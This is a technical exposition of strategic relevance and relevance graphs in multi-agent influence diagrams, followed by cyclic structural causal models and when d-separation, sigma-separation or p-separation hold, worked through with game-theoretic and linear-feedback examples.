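A decision D strategically relies on another decision D′ if changing only the rule at D′ can make an optimal rule at D suboptimal. D′ is then strategically relevant to D. A rule at D is optimal if no other rule at D would give D's agent a higher expected utility while all the other decisions' rules stay fixed.

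*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) adds a condition about situations that have probability zero. Suppose a neighbour's tree can get sick only if somebody poisons it, and nobody does. The rule "never call a tree doctor, even for a sick tree" is then optimal, but it stops being optimal if somebody starts using poison. This shouldn't count as reliance, because the neighbour could have chosen a rule that is optimal in both cases without knowing anything about the poisoner.

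Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance is called s-reachability. To build the whole relevance graph with it:

1. Pick a decision D and list the utilities of its agent that lie downstream of D.
2. Pick another decision D′ and give it a new parent, which stands for its decision rule.
3. Treat D and everything the agent observes at D as known, and use d-separation to check whether an open path leads from the new parent to any of the listed utilities.
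4. If there is an open path, draw an arrow from the rule at D′ to the rule at D.
5. Repeat this for every ordered pair of decisions.

The time this takes grows with the square of the number of variables in the diagram.

In Koller and Milch's main example, Alice considers poisoning Bob's tree, which blocks her view. Bob sees whether the tree is sick and may call a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build a patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not how the tree is. Bob's rule doesn't rely on either of Alice's, because seeing the tree's condition blocks the path from the poisoning to the tree's death. Alice's patio rule relies on Bob's, because a visit from the doctor is evidence about the tree only if she knows when Bob calls one. Her poisoning rule relies on both other rules. So one can work out Bob's rule first, then the patio rule, then the poisoning rule.

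An agent who sees another's act may still need to know the rule behind it. Koller and Milch give the example of a card game in which one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and a second player sees only the bet. The bet is a collider between the first player's rule and the card, so observing it opens a path from the rule to the card and on to the second player's winnings. The second player can infer a good card from a bet if the first player never bluffs, but can infer little if the first player always bets.

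The test is sound, meaning that if it finds no open path, D doesn't rely on D′, whatever the probabilities and payoffs in the diagram. It is also complete, meaning that if it finds an open path, D relies on D′ for some probabilities and payoffs, though not necessarily those in the actual problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player's payoff depends on both acts, so the test produces arrows in both directions. But neither rule relies on the other, because defecting is better whatever the other player does.

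The direction of the arrows varies between papers. In 2001, Koller and Milch drew them from the relying decision to the decision it relies on, but they reversed this in 2003. A footnote in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) explains that the change made the arrows resemble those of a Bayesian network. Hammond and colleagues used the older convention in 2021 and the newer one in 2023. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024) uses the older one, and *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the newer one. The phrase "reachable from" also changes direction between papers. Reversing every arrow leaves the cycles unchanged, but one should then solve the decisions in the opposite order relative to the arrows. Here, arrows run from a rule to the rules that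 rely on it, as in a mechanised graph.

### The job market, worked through

In the job-market game, half of all workers are hard-working, and the firm sees only whether a worker has a degree. As before, a job is worth 5 to the worker, and a degree costs 1 or 2 depending on the worker's temperament. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard-working worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for rejecting a hard-working one.

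The firm's rule is relevant to the worker's because a path runs from the firm's rule through the hiring decision to the worker's utility, and the worker observes nothing on that path. The worker's rule is relevant to the firm's, as in the card game, because the firm observes the degree, which is a collider between the worker's rule and the worker's temperament, and temperament affects the firm's utility. Each rule is relevant to the other, so the relevance graph has a cycle.

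Let h be the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given whether the applicant has a degree. Hiring is worth 3h − 2(1 − h) = 5h − 2 to the firm, and rejecting is worth −h, so the firm should hire if h is above 1/3.

Let a be the chance of getting a job with a degree and b the chance without one. The degree adds 5(a − b) to the expected value of applying, so a hard worker should study if a − b is above 1/5, and a lazy worker should study if it is above 2/5.

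Suppose nobody studies. Half of the applicants without a degree are hard-working, which is above 1/3, so the firm hires them all. Since everyone is sure to be hired without a degree, nobody has a reason to get one. The firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates can be anything.

Now suppose everybody studies and the firm hires only graduates. Half of the graduates are hard-working, so the firm is right to hire graduates. A degree raises an applicant's chance of a job from 0 to 1. The job adds 5 to the applicant's payoff and studying subtracts at most 2, so everybody is right to study. The firm never meets an applicant without a degree, so its rule of rejecting such applicants doesn't lower its payoff.

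Both pairs of rules are equilibria, so the cycle has more than one solution. Hammond and colleagues also list a third equilibrium, in which half of the hard workers and none of the lazy workers study. Then 1/3 of the applicants without a degree are hard-working, so the firm is indifferent about hiring them. If it hires 80% of them, a − b is 1/5, which makes hard workers indifferent about studying.

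| | Nobody studies | Half of the hard workers study | Everybody studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job with a degree | anything | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of a job without one | 100% | 80% | 0% (up to 60% also works) |
| Worker's average payoff | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Firm's average payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The firm does equally well in all three equilibria, but the worker doesn't. Each side's rule also works only if the other side follows the rule from the same equilibrium. If nobody studies because workers expect the first equilibrium, while the firm hires only graduates because it expects the last one, nobody gets a job, and the worker's payoff is 0 and the firm's is −0.5.

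Fixing one of the rules from outside cuts the arrows into it, which breaks this cycle. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* considers such an intervention on one of several learning agents, and contrasts it with leaving the agents to organise themselves and with using a coordinator that sends signals to all of them.

### One agent with two decisions

A single agent's decision rules can form a cycle. Suppose two instances of a program run on separate machines, and each must choose key 0 or key 1 without seeing the other's choice. The program's utility is 1 if the keys match and 0 otherwise. The instances are numbered, so the program can have a different rule for each. A path runs from each rule through its instance's choice to the shared utility, so each rule is relevant to the other.

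For three pairs of rules, changing just one rule cannot improve the result: both instances choose 0, both choose 1, or both choose at random with equal probability. The random pair succeeds only half the time. If a match on key 1 is worth 10 and a match on key 0 is worth 1, changing one rule still cannot improve on "both choose 0", so a method that adjusts one rule at a time can get stuck at 1 instead of reaching 10.

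Two conditions on an agent's memory are useful here:

- An agent has perfect recall if its decisions have an order in which it knows, at each one, all its earlier choices and everything it knew when it made them.
- An agent has sufficient recall if the relevance graph restricted to its own rules has no cycle.

Perfect recall implies sufficient recall, but an agent can have sufficient recall without perfect recall. For example, someone who has forgotten what they ate for lunch can still choose a film for the evening if lunch doesn't affect how much they will enjoy the film. The two-instance program has neither perfect nor sufficient recall.

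An agent with sufficient recall can find a best response to the others by working backwards, optimising each of its rules after the rules it relies on. If every agent has sufficient recall, the game has at least one equilibrium in behavioural policies, which randomise independently at each decision. Cycles between different agents don't prevent this. In the job market, each agent has only one decision, so both have sufficient recall. If the whole relevance graph is acyclic, one can solve the entire game rule by rule. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) applies the same notion of reliance to models with a single agent.

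Without sufficient recall, there may be no equilibrium in behavioural policies. Hammond and colleagues prove this with a game that amounts to the two-instance program playing against an opponent who guesses the key. The program gets 1 if its keys match and the opponent guesses wrong, −1 if they match and the opponent guesses right, and −2 if they differ. The opponent's payoffs are the negatives of these.

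If the opponent always guesses the same key, both instances should choose the other one, and then the opponent should switch. So in any equilibrium the opponent has to randomise, which is optimal only if "both 0" and "both 1" are equally likely. If the instances choose key 1 with probabilities p and q, this means that

pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), and therefore p + q = 1.

The keys then match with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, and the program's expected payoff is at most −1. But the program could get at least 0 by having both instances choose whichever key the opponent guesses less often. So no pair of behavioural policies is an equilibrium.

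An equilibrium does exist if the program can toss one coin before the instances separate and have both follow it. The opponent then guesses at random, and everyone's expected payoff is 0. Game theorists call this a mixed policy because it randomises once over complete plans. In a causal graph, the coin is a common cause of the two choices. The original graph has no such cause and implies that the choices are independent, so a modeller who allows mixed policies should add a node for the coin. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows how to solve games with forgetful agents using mixed policies and two kinds of correlated equilibrium.

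Another approach treats each situation in which the agent may have to choose as a separate player. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) does this to apply learning methods from game theory, and so uses equilibrium concepts for problems with only one agent. For the two-instance program, an equilibrium between these players may be one of the inferior pairs.

If the instances aren't numbered, neither can tell which one it is, and the program has a single rule for both. This resembles what *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls absentmindedness, where a player cannot tell whether they have been in the same situation before. The graph then has one rule node with arrows to both choices, and contains no cycle. If the rule chooses key 1 with probability p, the keys match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so always choosing the same key is best.

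### Solving the game one component at a time

A graph with cycles may still contain parts that one can solve separately. Koller and Milch's algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the relevance graph into strongly connected components. These are the largest groups of decisions in which one can follow arrows from any member to any other. A decision that isn't in any cycle forms a group by itself.
2. Order the groups so that each comes after all the groups it relies on. This is always possible, because the arrows between groups form no cycle.
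3. Give every decision a provisional rule in which each act has positive probability.
4. Treat the first group as a small game, find an equilibrium of it, and replace the provisional rules of its members with the solution.
5. Do the same for the next group, keeping the rules already found, until no group is left.

Koller and Milch prove that the result is an equilibrium of the whole game if every agent has perfect recall. The provisional rules do no harm because the group under consideration doesn't rely on them.

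They tested the algorithm on a game in which builders extend a road from north to south, with a plot of land on each side at every stage. Each owner sees what stands immediately to the north and then chooses one of three types of building. The owner's payoff also depends on the buildings across the road and to the south. Owners who face each other rely on each other, so each group has two members. Each pair also relies on the pair to the south, so the algorithm starts at the southern end, where the last decisions are made. With only four plots, a standard method would need a table with more than 10²⁷ entries. The algorithm solved a road with 34 plots in an hour and 21 minutes.

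This doesn't help if the whole game is a single component, as in the job market. The algorithm also returns just one equilibrium. If a group has several equilibria, the choice among them can change the solution of every later group, so finding the alternatives requires solving the later groups separately for each one.

Even then, the algorithm leaves out some equilibria. Hammond and colleagues describe a warehouse where one robot moves quickly or slowly, and a second robot sees this and decides whether to patrol and repair breakages. The second robot gets 6 if everything is in good repair, and loses 1 if it patrols. A quick move breaks something a third of the time, so the second robot then expects 5 from patrolling and 4 from staying put. After a slow move, it gets 5 from patrolling and 6 from staying put. The algorithm solves the second robot's decision first and has it patrol only after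 quick moves. In another equilibrium, the second robot would patrol after either move, and the first always moves quickly. Patrolling after a slow move would be a poor response, but it doesn't lower the second robot's payoff because the first robot never moves slowly. Game theorists call such a response a non-credible threat and often want to exclude equilibria that include one, but they are still equilibria by the basic definition.

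### What a causal question returns

A graph with a cycle among its rules yields predictions only once we specify how the agents choose. Hammond and colleagues give each decision a rationality relation, which lists, for each setting of the other mechanisms, the rules the agent might adopt. Each list has at least one rule, and several if the agent is indifferent between rules. A best-response relation lists the rules that maximise expected utility. Another relation might list every rule whose expected utility is within some small amount of the maximum.

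A rational outcome is a combination of decision rules in which each rule is a rational response to the others. If rational responses are defined as best responses and each agent makes one decision, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Each rational outcome gives one probability distribution, so the model represents a set of distributions, which may be empty or contain one or more.

A causal question then has an answer for each outcome. In the job market, one could ask about the worker's average payoff in three situations:

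| What somebody learns or does | Nobody studies | Half of the hard workers study | Everybody studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns that the worker studied | ruled out | 4 | 3.5 |
| Learns that the worker's rule is "always study" | ruled out | ruled out | 3.5 |
| Forces the worker to study after the firm has chosen its rule | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Learning about the act eliminates one equilibrium, and learning about the rule eliminates two. The intervention eliminates none, because the agents chose their rules before it happened. In the first equilibrium, the firm can hire graduates with any probability q, so a worker forced to study gets 5q − 1.5 on average. Every value from −1.5 to 3.5 is therefore possible, although Hammond and colleagues give only the two endpoints as the answer.

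An analyst can report an answer for each equilibrium or give the bounds, here −1.5 and 3.5. Another option is to ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, which sometimes gives a definite answer even when the bounds are wide. The worker's average payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium, and forcing the worker to study changes it to at most 3.5, so this doesn't make the worker better off on average in any equilibrium. Getting a single number would require assigning probabilities to the equilibria, and the game provides no basis for that.

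It is harder to say what would have happened if the agents had known about a change. Suppose nobody studies, and we ask what workers would have done if degrees had been free. The new game may have several equilibria, and it isn't clear how much the old equilibrium helps predict which one would have occurred. Hammond and colleagues mostly recompute all the rules and ignore which equilibrium people were in. They also describe an alternative that goes through the strongly connected components in order and keeps every rule the change doesn't affect.

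Using a best-response relation also means taking a side in the dispute between decision theories, because each agent compares its own rules while all other rules stay fixed. Twins with the same code would both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. If Newcomb's predictor is a player who gains by predicting correctly, the only equilibrium is that the agent takes both boxes and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph, by contrast, changing the agent's rule changes the predictor's mechanism. A relevance graph built from best responses would omit this effect, so a modeller who wants it has to specify which mechanisms change together, or let the agent commit to its rule first, like the leader in the game that Mishra and colleagues use.

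### Dropping information that seems useless

Removing information arrows can make a game much easier to solve, because the number of possible rules at a decision grows exponentially with the number of observations. Milch and Koller call an observation ignorable if the agent has an optimal rule that ignores it, whatever the other rules are. One can check this with d-separation. Milch and Koller prove that if all agents have sufficient recall, removing ignorable observations step by step gives a smaller diagram whose equilibria are all equilibria of the original.

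But the original diagram may have better equilibria that the smaller one lacks. Milch and Koller imagine a robot that wants to eat at the same restaurant as a movie star. The robot knows which of two restaurants has better food but doesn't care about food. The star cares only about food and doesn't know which restaurant is better, but sees where the robot goes. In the best equilibrium, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows, so both always get what they want.

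The information about food is ignorable for the robot because it never helps the robot meet the star. Once its arrow is removed, the robot's choice carries no information about food, so the star can ignore that choice too. If each restaurant is equally likely to be the better one, the star now gets the better food only half the time. The removal passed the test because it makes no difference to the robot, but it does matter to the star. Milch and Koller suggest "Would anyone care if agent a ignored X at D?" as a better test, but they leave its definition to future work.

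This can also distort causal conclusions. In the original diagram, telling the robot more about the food improves the star's meal in the equilibrium that both prefer, but in the smaller diagram it never does.

Without sufficient recall, the smaller diagram can even have equilibria that the original lacks. In another of Milch and Koller's examples, the star wants to avoid the robot tonight and again next week. The star gets some extra utility for choosing the same restaurant both times, but by next week will have forgotten tonight's choice. The star also knows which restaurant sponsored this year's winning youth baseball team, and the robot doesn't. If the star didn't know this either, the only equilibrium would be for everyone to choose at random. Knowing it, the star can go to the sponsor's restaurant both times, and the robot still can't predict the choice. The baseball result does the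 same job as the coin shared by the two instances of the program.

### Agents who disagree about the game

So far, we have assumed that all agents know the same game and know that the others know it. Some recent work drops this assumption. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) introduces a causal Bayesian game for agents who are uncertain about the causal structure. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) lets agents have different diagrams and different beliefs about one another's diagrams. It arranges these beliefs in a tree, where each node represents what an agent believes according to the node above. In one example, an AI agent is wrong about both the game and what a human believes.

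Different beliefs can remove a cycle. Suppose the worker wrongly thinks that the firm can see temperament, and the firm knows about this mistake. The worker's diagram then has an arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. Observing temperament blocks the path from the worker's rule to the firm's utility, so in this diagram the firm's rule doesn't rely on the worker's. The worker expects the firm to hire hard workers and reject lazy ones whether or not they have a degree, and therefore doesn't study.

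The firm can work this out from the worker's diagram. It then expects applicants without degrees, half of them hard-working, and hires them all. The lazy workers get jobs they didn't expect. The equilibrium in which everybody studies has disappeared, because we can now solve the worker's rule before the firm's. We can solve them in this order because the chain of beliefs about beliefs ends. If both know the true game, know that the other knows it, and so on without end, the original cycle returns.

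## Calculating with a graph that keeps its cycle

Sometimes the cycle has to stay in the graph, for example because two variables settle too quickly for anyone to record the steps in between, or because a chain of beliefs about beliefs has no last member. The modeller keeps the arrows in both directions and treats the structural equations as conditions that must all hold at once. Biologists, engineers and economists have long used such models for feedback. These models give definite answers for many cyclic graphs, but some rules that hold for acyclic graphs fail for cyclic ones.

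### Two variables that cause each other

Suppose X and Y influence each other linearly:

X = aY + e₁ and Y = bX + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, uses such a pair to separate three questions: whether the equations have a solution, whether a process of adjustment reaches it, and what an intervention would do.

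Substituting the second equation into the first gives (1 − ab)X = e₁ + ae₂. If ab is not 1, there is exactly one solution:

X = (e₁ + ae₂) / (1 − ab) and Y = (be₁ + e₂) / (1 − ab).

Let a = b = 0.5. Each variable then has a variance of 1.25/0.5625, or about 2.22, and their covariance is 1/0.5625, or about 1.78. The slope of the regression of Y on X is the covariance divided by the variance of X, which is 0.8. But setting X to a value x deletes the first equation and leaves Y = 0.5x + e₂, so each unit added to X raises Y by only 0.5.

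The regression overstates the effect because X contains some of Y's noise. When e₂ is high, Y is high, and this raises X. An intervention on X removes Y's influence on X, so its effect on Y is the same as in a graph with a single arrow from X to Y.

Adding 1 to the right-hand side of X's equation leaves the loop intact and has a larger effect, raising X by 1/(1 − ab) = 1.33 and Y by 0.67. Dividing Y's increase by X's again gives b = 0.5, so we can use an outside influence that acts directly only on X to find b, even if nobody can set X.

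The factorisation over parents also changes. If p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the noise terms, the joint density of the pair is

p(x, y) = |1 − ab| × p₁(x − ay) × p₂(y − bx).

In an acyclic graph the first factor is always 1. Here it is 0.75, and without it the density would add up to 1.33.

If ab = 1 and the noise is normally distributed, the model has no solution. For example, when a = 2 and b = 0.5, the equations require e₁ + 2e₂ = 0, which has probability zero.

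### A solution that no process reaches

Let a = 2 and b = 1. Since ab = 2, the equations have exactly one solution for every value of the noise. Suppose X and Y are the numbers of missiles held by two nations, and both noise terms equal 10. The first nation wants ten more than twice its rival's number, and the second wants ten more than its rival's number. The solution is X = −30 and Y = −20.

If both nations start with nothing and respond to last year's count, they have 10 missiles each after one year, then 30 and 20, then 50 and 40, then 90 and 60. Their distance from the solution doubles every two years. The solution also changes in the wrong direction. If the second nation becomes more fearful and e₂ rises by 1, the solution falls by 2 for X and by 1 for Y, while the real arsenals grow faster.

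A system of equations can have a solution that no process reaches. Step-by-step adjustment of the pair converges from every starting point only if ab is strictly between −1 and 1.

Convergence can also depend on the speed of adjustment. If a = 2 and b = −2, full adjustment at every step overshoots, and the distance from the solution quadruples every two steps. But if both variables move continuously toward their targets, they spiral into the solution. For larger linear systems, Ni gives both conditions using the eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix. Step-by-step adjustment converges if all of them have an absolute value below 1, and continuous adjustment at equal speeds converges if all of them have a real part below 1.

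The slope of 0.8 also assumes that each unit keeps the same noise while it settles. If new noise arrives at every step, X and Y never settle and are uncorrelated at any one time, so the slope is 0 even though the coefficients are still a = b = 0.5. The modeller therefore has to specify whether the noise represents lasting differences between units or fresh disturbances.

Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles*, give a condition that guarantees that a loop in a nonlinear system has exactly one solution and that repeated updating reaches it from any starting point. The condition is that, with the loop's outside inputs held fixed, updating all its variables once always shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed proportion.

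### Simple models

Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, define a model separately from its solutions. The model consists of the possible values of each variable, independent distributions for the noise, and one function per variable. A solution is a set of random variables that has the right noise distribution and satisfies all the equations with probability 1. A model can therefore have no solution, and one can still intervene on it.

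A model is solvable with respect to a subset of its variables if some function of the subset's inputs gives values that satisfy the subset's equations. The inputs are the subset's noise terms and any outside variables with arrows into it. The model is uniquely solvable with respect to the subset if each setting of the inputs allows exactly one solution. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) follows Bongers et al. in calling a model "simple" if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset.

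Acyclic models are always simple, and the linear pair is simple whenever ab is not 1. When a graph has a cycle, its arrows alone don't show how many solutions the model has. For example, suppose Y = X and e is not 0. If X = Y − Y² + e², there are two solutions, X = e and X = −e, but if X = Y + e², there are none, even though both models have the same graph. Forré and Mooij compare such systems to three gears that lock because they all mesh with one another, although any two of them could turn.

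Three operations keep a simple model simple:

- Setting variables to fixed values. The equations that remain belong to a subset that already had a unique solution.
- Leaving variables out, which statisticians call marginalisation. One replaces each omitted variable with its unique solution in terms of the others.
- Adding a second copy of the model with the same noise, in order to ask what would have happened under a different intervention. Any subset of the doubled model splits into two parts, and each has a unique solution.

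Replacing one equation with another is not on this list because it can turn a simple model into one with no solution, as happens when b = 0.5 and a changes from 0.5 to 2. A decision rule is the equation for a decision, so changing the rule carries the same risk. When the predictor's announcement P always equals the act D and the agent always chooses 0, the model is simple, and forcing the act to be 1 leaves it simple. If the agent follows the contrarian rule instead, the model has no solution. An agent who compares acts in a simple model can therefore rely on every comparison, but an agent who compares rules has to check each rule separately.

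### Interventions that create or destroy solutions

If a model isn't simple, even setting a variable to a fixed value can destroy its only solution. Bongers and colleagues give an example with three variables, which one can read as two quantities X and Y that drive each other and a regulator R that responds to X:

X = Y + e₁, Y = X + R + e₂, R = −X + e₃.

In the second equation, R cancels X, which leaves Y = e₂ + e₃. Then X = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ and R = −e₁ − e₂, so there is exactly one solution. If we set R to 1, the first two equations become X = Y + e₁ and Y = X + 1 + e₂. These both hold only if e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero. If we also set Y to 1, there is a solution again, with X = 1 + e₁.

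Suppose R is an agent's choice. A causal decision theorist cuts the arrows into R and compares the results of do(R = r) for different values of r. But for any r, the remaining equations have a solution only if e₁ + e₂ = −r, so none of the acts has an expected utility. The agent's present rule does have an expected utility, because its response to X makes the equations solvable. Checking the pair {X, Y} on its own reveals the problem beforehand, because X and Y have no solution for a fixed R.

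Despite the failure, something would still happen if the regulator stopped responding. X and Y would probably keep changing in response to each other, which a model of steady states can't describe. The modeller can describe it by unrolling the graph over time.

An intervention can also create a solution. The model with the contrarian agent and the always-accurate predictor has no joint distribution, but if somebody forces the act to be 0, the equation P = D gives a prediction of 0. We can then work out what each forced act would lead to, but we can't compare that with what happens when nobody intervenes.

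### When d-separation fails

Many uses of a causal graph depend on d-separation. Forré and Mooij show that it can fail in a ring of four variables, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ → X₁. Each variable depends on the one before it through an S-shaped curve:

Xᵢ = tanh(0.9Xᵢ₋₁ + 0.5) + eᵢ.

Suppose four people with opinions X₁, X₂, X₃ and X₄ sit in a circle, in that order, and each partly adopts the opinion of the person on the left. X₁ and X₃ are then dependent given X₂ and X₄, although d-separation implies that they are independent. The two paths between X₁ and X₃, one through X₂ and one through X₄, contain no colliders, so conditioning on X₂ and X₄ should block both.

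The reason lies in the extra factor in the density. For a ring, the general formula that Ni gives is the product of the four noise densities times

1 − s₁s₂s₃s₄,

where sᵢ is the slope of the curve at Xᵢ. Once X₂ and X₄ are known, the noise densities split into a part that involves only X₁ and a part that involves only X₃, as independence requires. The extra factor doesn't split in this way. The slope is 0.9 at the steepest point of the curve and close to 0 far away from it. If X₂ and X₄ are both at the steepest point, the factor is about 0.34 when X₁ and X₃ are there too, and about 1 when either of them is far away. Independence would require

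(both steep) × (both far) = (only X₁ steep) × (only X₃ steep),

but the left side is 0.34 and the right side is 1. In a linear ring the slopes are constant, so the factor is constant too, and d-separation gives the right answer.

A more cautious test called σ-separation takes this into account. Like Koller and Milch's algorithm for games, it divides the graph into strongly connected components. In the version that Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, gives, a set of observed variables blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

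- An end of the path is observed.
- The path contains a collider that is unobserved and has no observed descendant.
- The path contains an observed variable that isn't a collider, and an arrow on the path leads from it to a variable outside its component.

Only the last condition differs from d-separation, where any observed non-collider blocks the path. In the ring, all four variables belong to one component, so observing X₂ and X₄ blocks no path between X₁ and X₃, and σ-separation doesn't imply that X₁ and X₃ are independent. If X₃ also influences a variable W outside the ring, observing X₃ blocks every path from X₁ to W, because the arrow from X₃ to W leaves the component. In an acyclic graph, every variable is a component by itself, so the two tests give the same result.

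Forré and Mooij prove that σ-separation implies independence in a class of models whose loops have compatible solutions, which includes the simple models. Under σ-separation, the usual rules still hold for paths that leave a component, but observing a variable doesn't block a path that continues inside its component.

Because of this caution, σ-separation sometimes misses real independences. Suppose two independent inputs each feed one member of a two-variable loop. d-separation implies that the inputs are independent given both loop variables, but σ-separation does not. *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (Pearl and Dechter, 2013; first published in 1996) describes such a model, in which the loop variables take values from 1 to 4. Each input, together with some noise, determines whether a switch is on. The values of the loop variables reveal the positions of both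 switches, so learning one input then adds no information about the other, as d-separation implies.

### Two papers that seem to contradict each other

In a footnote to their 2024 paper on causal games, Mishra and colleagues write that d-separation remains valid in cyclic graphs, and cite a theorem by Pearl and Dechter. Other researchers cite Neal's counterexample to that theorem, from *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (2011, first published in 2000).

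Pearl and Dechter's theorem has three conditions. Each variable has finitely many possible values, the noise terms are independent, and the equations have exactly one solution for all values of the noise. Neal's model satisfies all three. It has seven variables that can be 0 or 1, and all sums are modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0:

- X₁, X₄ and X₅ are independent fair coins.
- X₂ = X₁ + X₃ and X₃ = X₁ + X₂. These equations are equivalent, so on their own they allow X₂ to be either 0 or 1.
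- X₆ and X₇ depend on s = X₂ + X₄ + X₅. If s = 0, both are 0. If s = 1, the equations are X₆ = X₇ + 1 and X₇ = X₆.

The last two equations contradict each other, like a contrarian agent and a predictor that is always right. The whole model can therefore hold only if s = 0, which means X₂ = X₄ + X₅. This fixes the value of X₂, which the earlier equations left open.

No arrow leads from X₆ or X₇ back to the other variables, so the d-separation test leaves them out when checking whether X₄ and X₅ are independent given X₂. The test finds no open path between X₄ and X₅. But if X₂ is 0, the coins X₄ and X₅ must match, because a mismatch would lead to a paradox later, so they are not independent.

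Neal traces the error to a step in the proof that assumes the equations of downstream variables can't restrict the variables upstream. Pearl suggested to him a repair that also requires some scheme for updating the variables along the arrows to reach the solution from any starting values. Under this condition, information flows only downstream. Neal's model fails the condition because X₆ and X₇ can flip back and forth forever.

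The linear pair with a = 2 and b = 1 has a unique solution but isn't stable. It is a counterexample to Pearl and Dechter's claim, made in a footnote, that the two properties are equivalent.

σ-separation also fails in Neal's example. It implies that X₄ and X₅ are independent, because the paths between them run through unobserved colliders, but they are dependent. Forré and Mooij's theorem doesn't apply here because the model isn't simple. The equations for X₂ and X₃ have two solutions, and those for X₆ and X₇ sometimes have none. In a simple model, the downstream equations always have exactly one solution, so they can't restrict the values of upstream variables. In such a model, the disputed step is correct, and d-separation holds if the variables have finitely many values.

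| Cyclic model with independent noise | Test that is safe |
|---|---|
| Linear, normally distributed noise, one solution | d-separation |
| Finitely many values, and either simple or with an updating scheme that always reaches the only solution | d-separation |
| Continuous, nonlinear and simple | σ-separation |
| Finitely many values and one solution, but nothing more known | neither |

The dispute matters less for causal games than the footnote suggests, because neither use of d-separation in these games needs a theorem about cycles. The first use is on the game's ordinary variables, which form an acyclic graph. The second is in the test for which rules are relevant to which others, which runs on a graph without arrows between mechanisms.

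Applying d-separation to the cycle of decision rules itself would be different. Decision rules that randomise can vary continuously, so Pearl and Dechter's theorem wouldn't cover them. A rationality relation may also permit several responses, but a structural causal model requires a function. The job-market game, for example, has no distribution of rules in which to look for independences.

### Probabilities when there are several solutions

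Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, propose a way to get one distribution even if the solution isn't unique. Their method applies to variables with finitely many values. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

1. Cut the loop at one variable. The variables that depend on it now receive a guess instead, drawn at random with equal probabilities.
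2. Run the resulting acyclic model.
3. Keep only the runs in which the variable turned out to equal the guess, and use the frequencies in these runs as probabilities.

If a single cut doesn't remove every cycle, more are needed. Ferradini and colleagues prove that the result doesn't depend on where the cuts are.

For an agent that does whatever a predictor announces, each of the two consistent outcomes has probability one half. In the earlier example, where the equations alone allowed any value from $0 to $100, the policy is now worth $50. For a contrarian agent, no runs are left, so the probabilities are still undefined.

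The method has a drawback when one model combines different kinds of agents, because the presence of the predictor seems to change how common each kind is. Suppose a third of all people always choose 0, a third conform and a third are contrarian. A random guess matches the first group's act half the time, the second group's always and the third group's never. Among the runs the method keeps, two thirds of the people conform, one third always choose 0, and nobody is contrarian.

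The common check that probabilities add up to 1 doesn't catch this. Ferradini and colleagues show that the product of a cyclic model's tables adds up to 1 exactly when the average number of solutions is 1. Here the three groups have one, two and no solutions, so the average is 1 and the product looks like an ordinary distribution.

This treatment makes sense for one of the cases Ferradini and colleagues consider, exotic solutions of general relativity in which causes form a loop in time. If such loops existed, the events around them would have to be consistent. But an ordinary predictor that meets a contrarian makes a mistake. Here the calculation describes only the cases in which the predictor happened to be right, and a decision-maker shouldn't mistake these for all cases.

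The same construction gives a third test for independence, p-separation. Two variables are p-separated given some observations if, for at least one way of cutting the loops, they are d-separated given those observations and the fact that all guesses matched. Variables that are p-separated are independent in every model whose variables take finitely many values, unless the model has no solution. The test also finds the dependence in Neal's model, because any cut in the loop between X₆ and X₇ adds an observed collider downstream of X₄ and X₅. In the ring of four variables, p-separation agrees with d-separation, so no model whose variables take finitely many values can produce the dependence that Forré and Mooij found there with continuous variables.

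### Finding the loop in data

Someone who has only data, and not the equations, may be unable to tell whether there is a loop. If the noise is normally distributed, the pair with a = b = 0.5 has the same distribution as an acyclic model in which X has variance 2.22 and Y equals 0.8X plus noise of variance 0.8. Setting X one unit higher raises Y by 0.5 in the cyclic model and by 0.8 in the acyclic one.

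If the noise isn't normally distributed, the data can rule out the acyclic model, but two cyclic ones remain. Solving each equation of the pair for the other variable gives

X = 2Y − 2e₂ and Y = 2X − 2e₁.

This linear pair, with a = b = 2, has exactly the same solution as the original, but setting X now has an effect of 2 instead of 0.5. Ni explains that assuming stability lets one choose between such candidates, as long as the cycles in the graph don't overlap. Here that assumption excludes the second pair, since ab = 4. The estimated effect then depends on the assumption that some process reached the solution, which data on the settled values alone can't confirm.

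Outside influences can help when cycles overlap. Ni reports that Jin and colleagues proved in 2025 that it is enough for every cycle to contain a variable with a known outside cause that directly affects no other variable. The proof applies to linear models with independent noise that isn't normally distributed.

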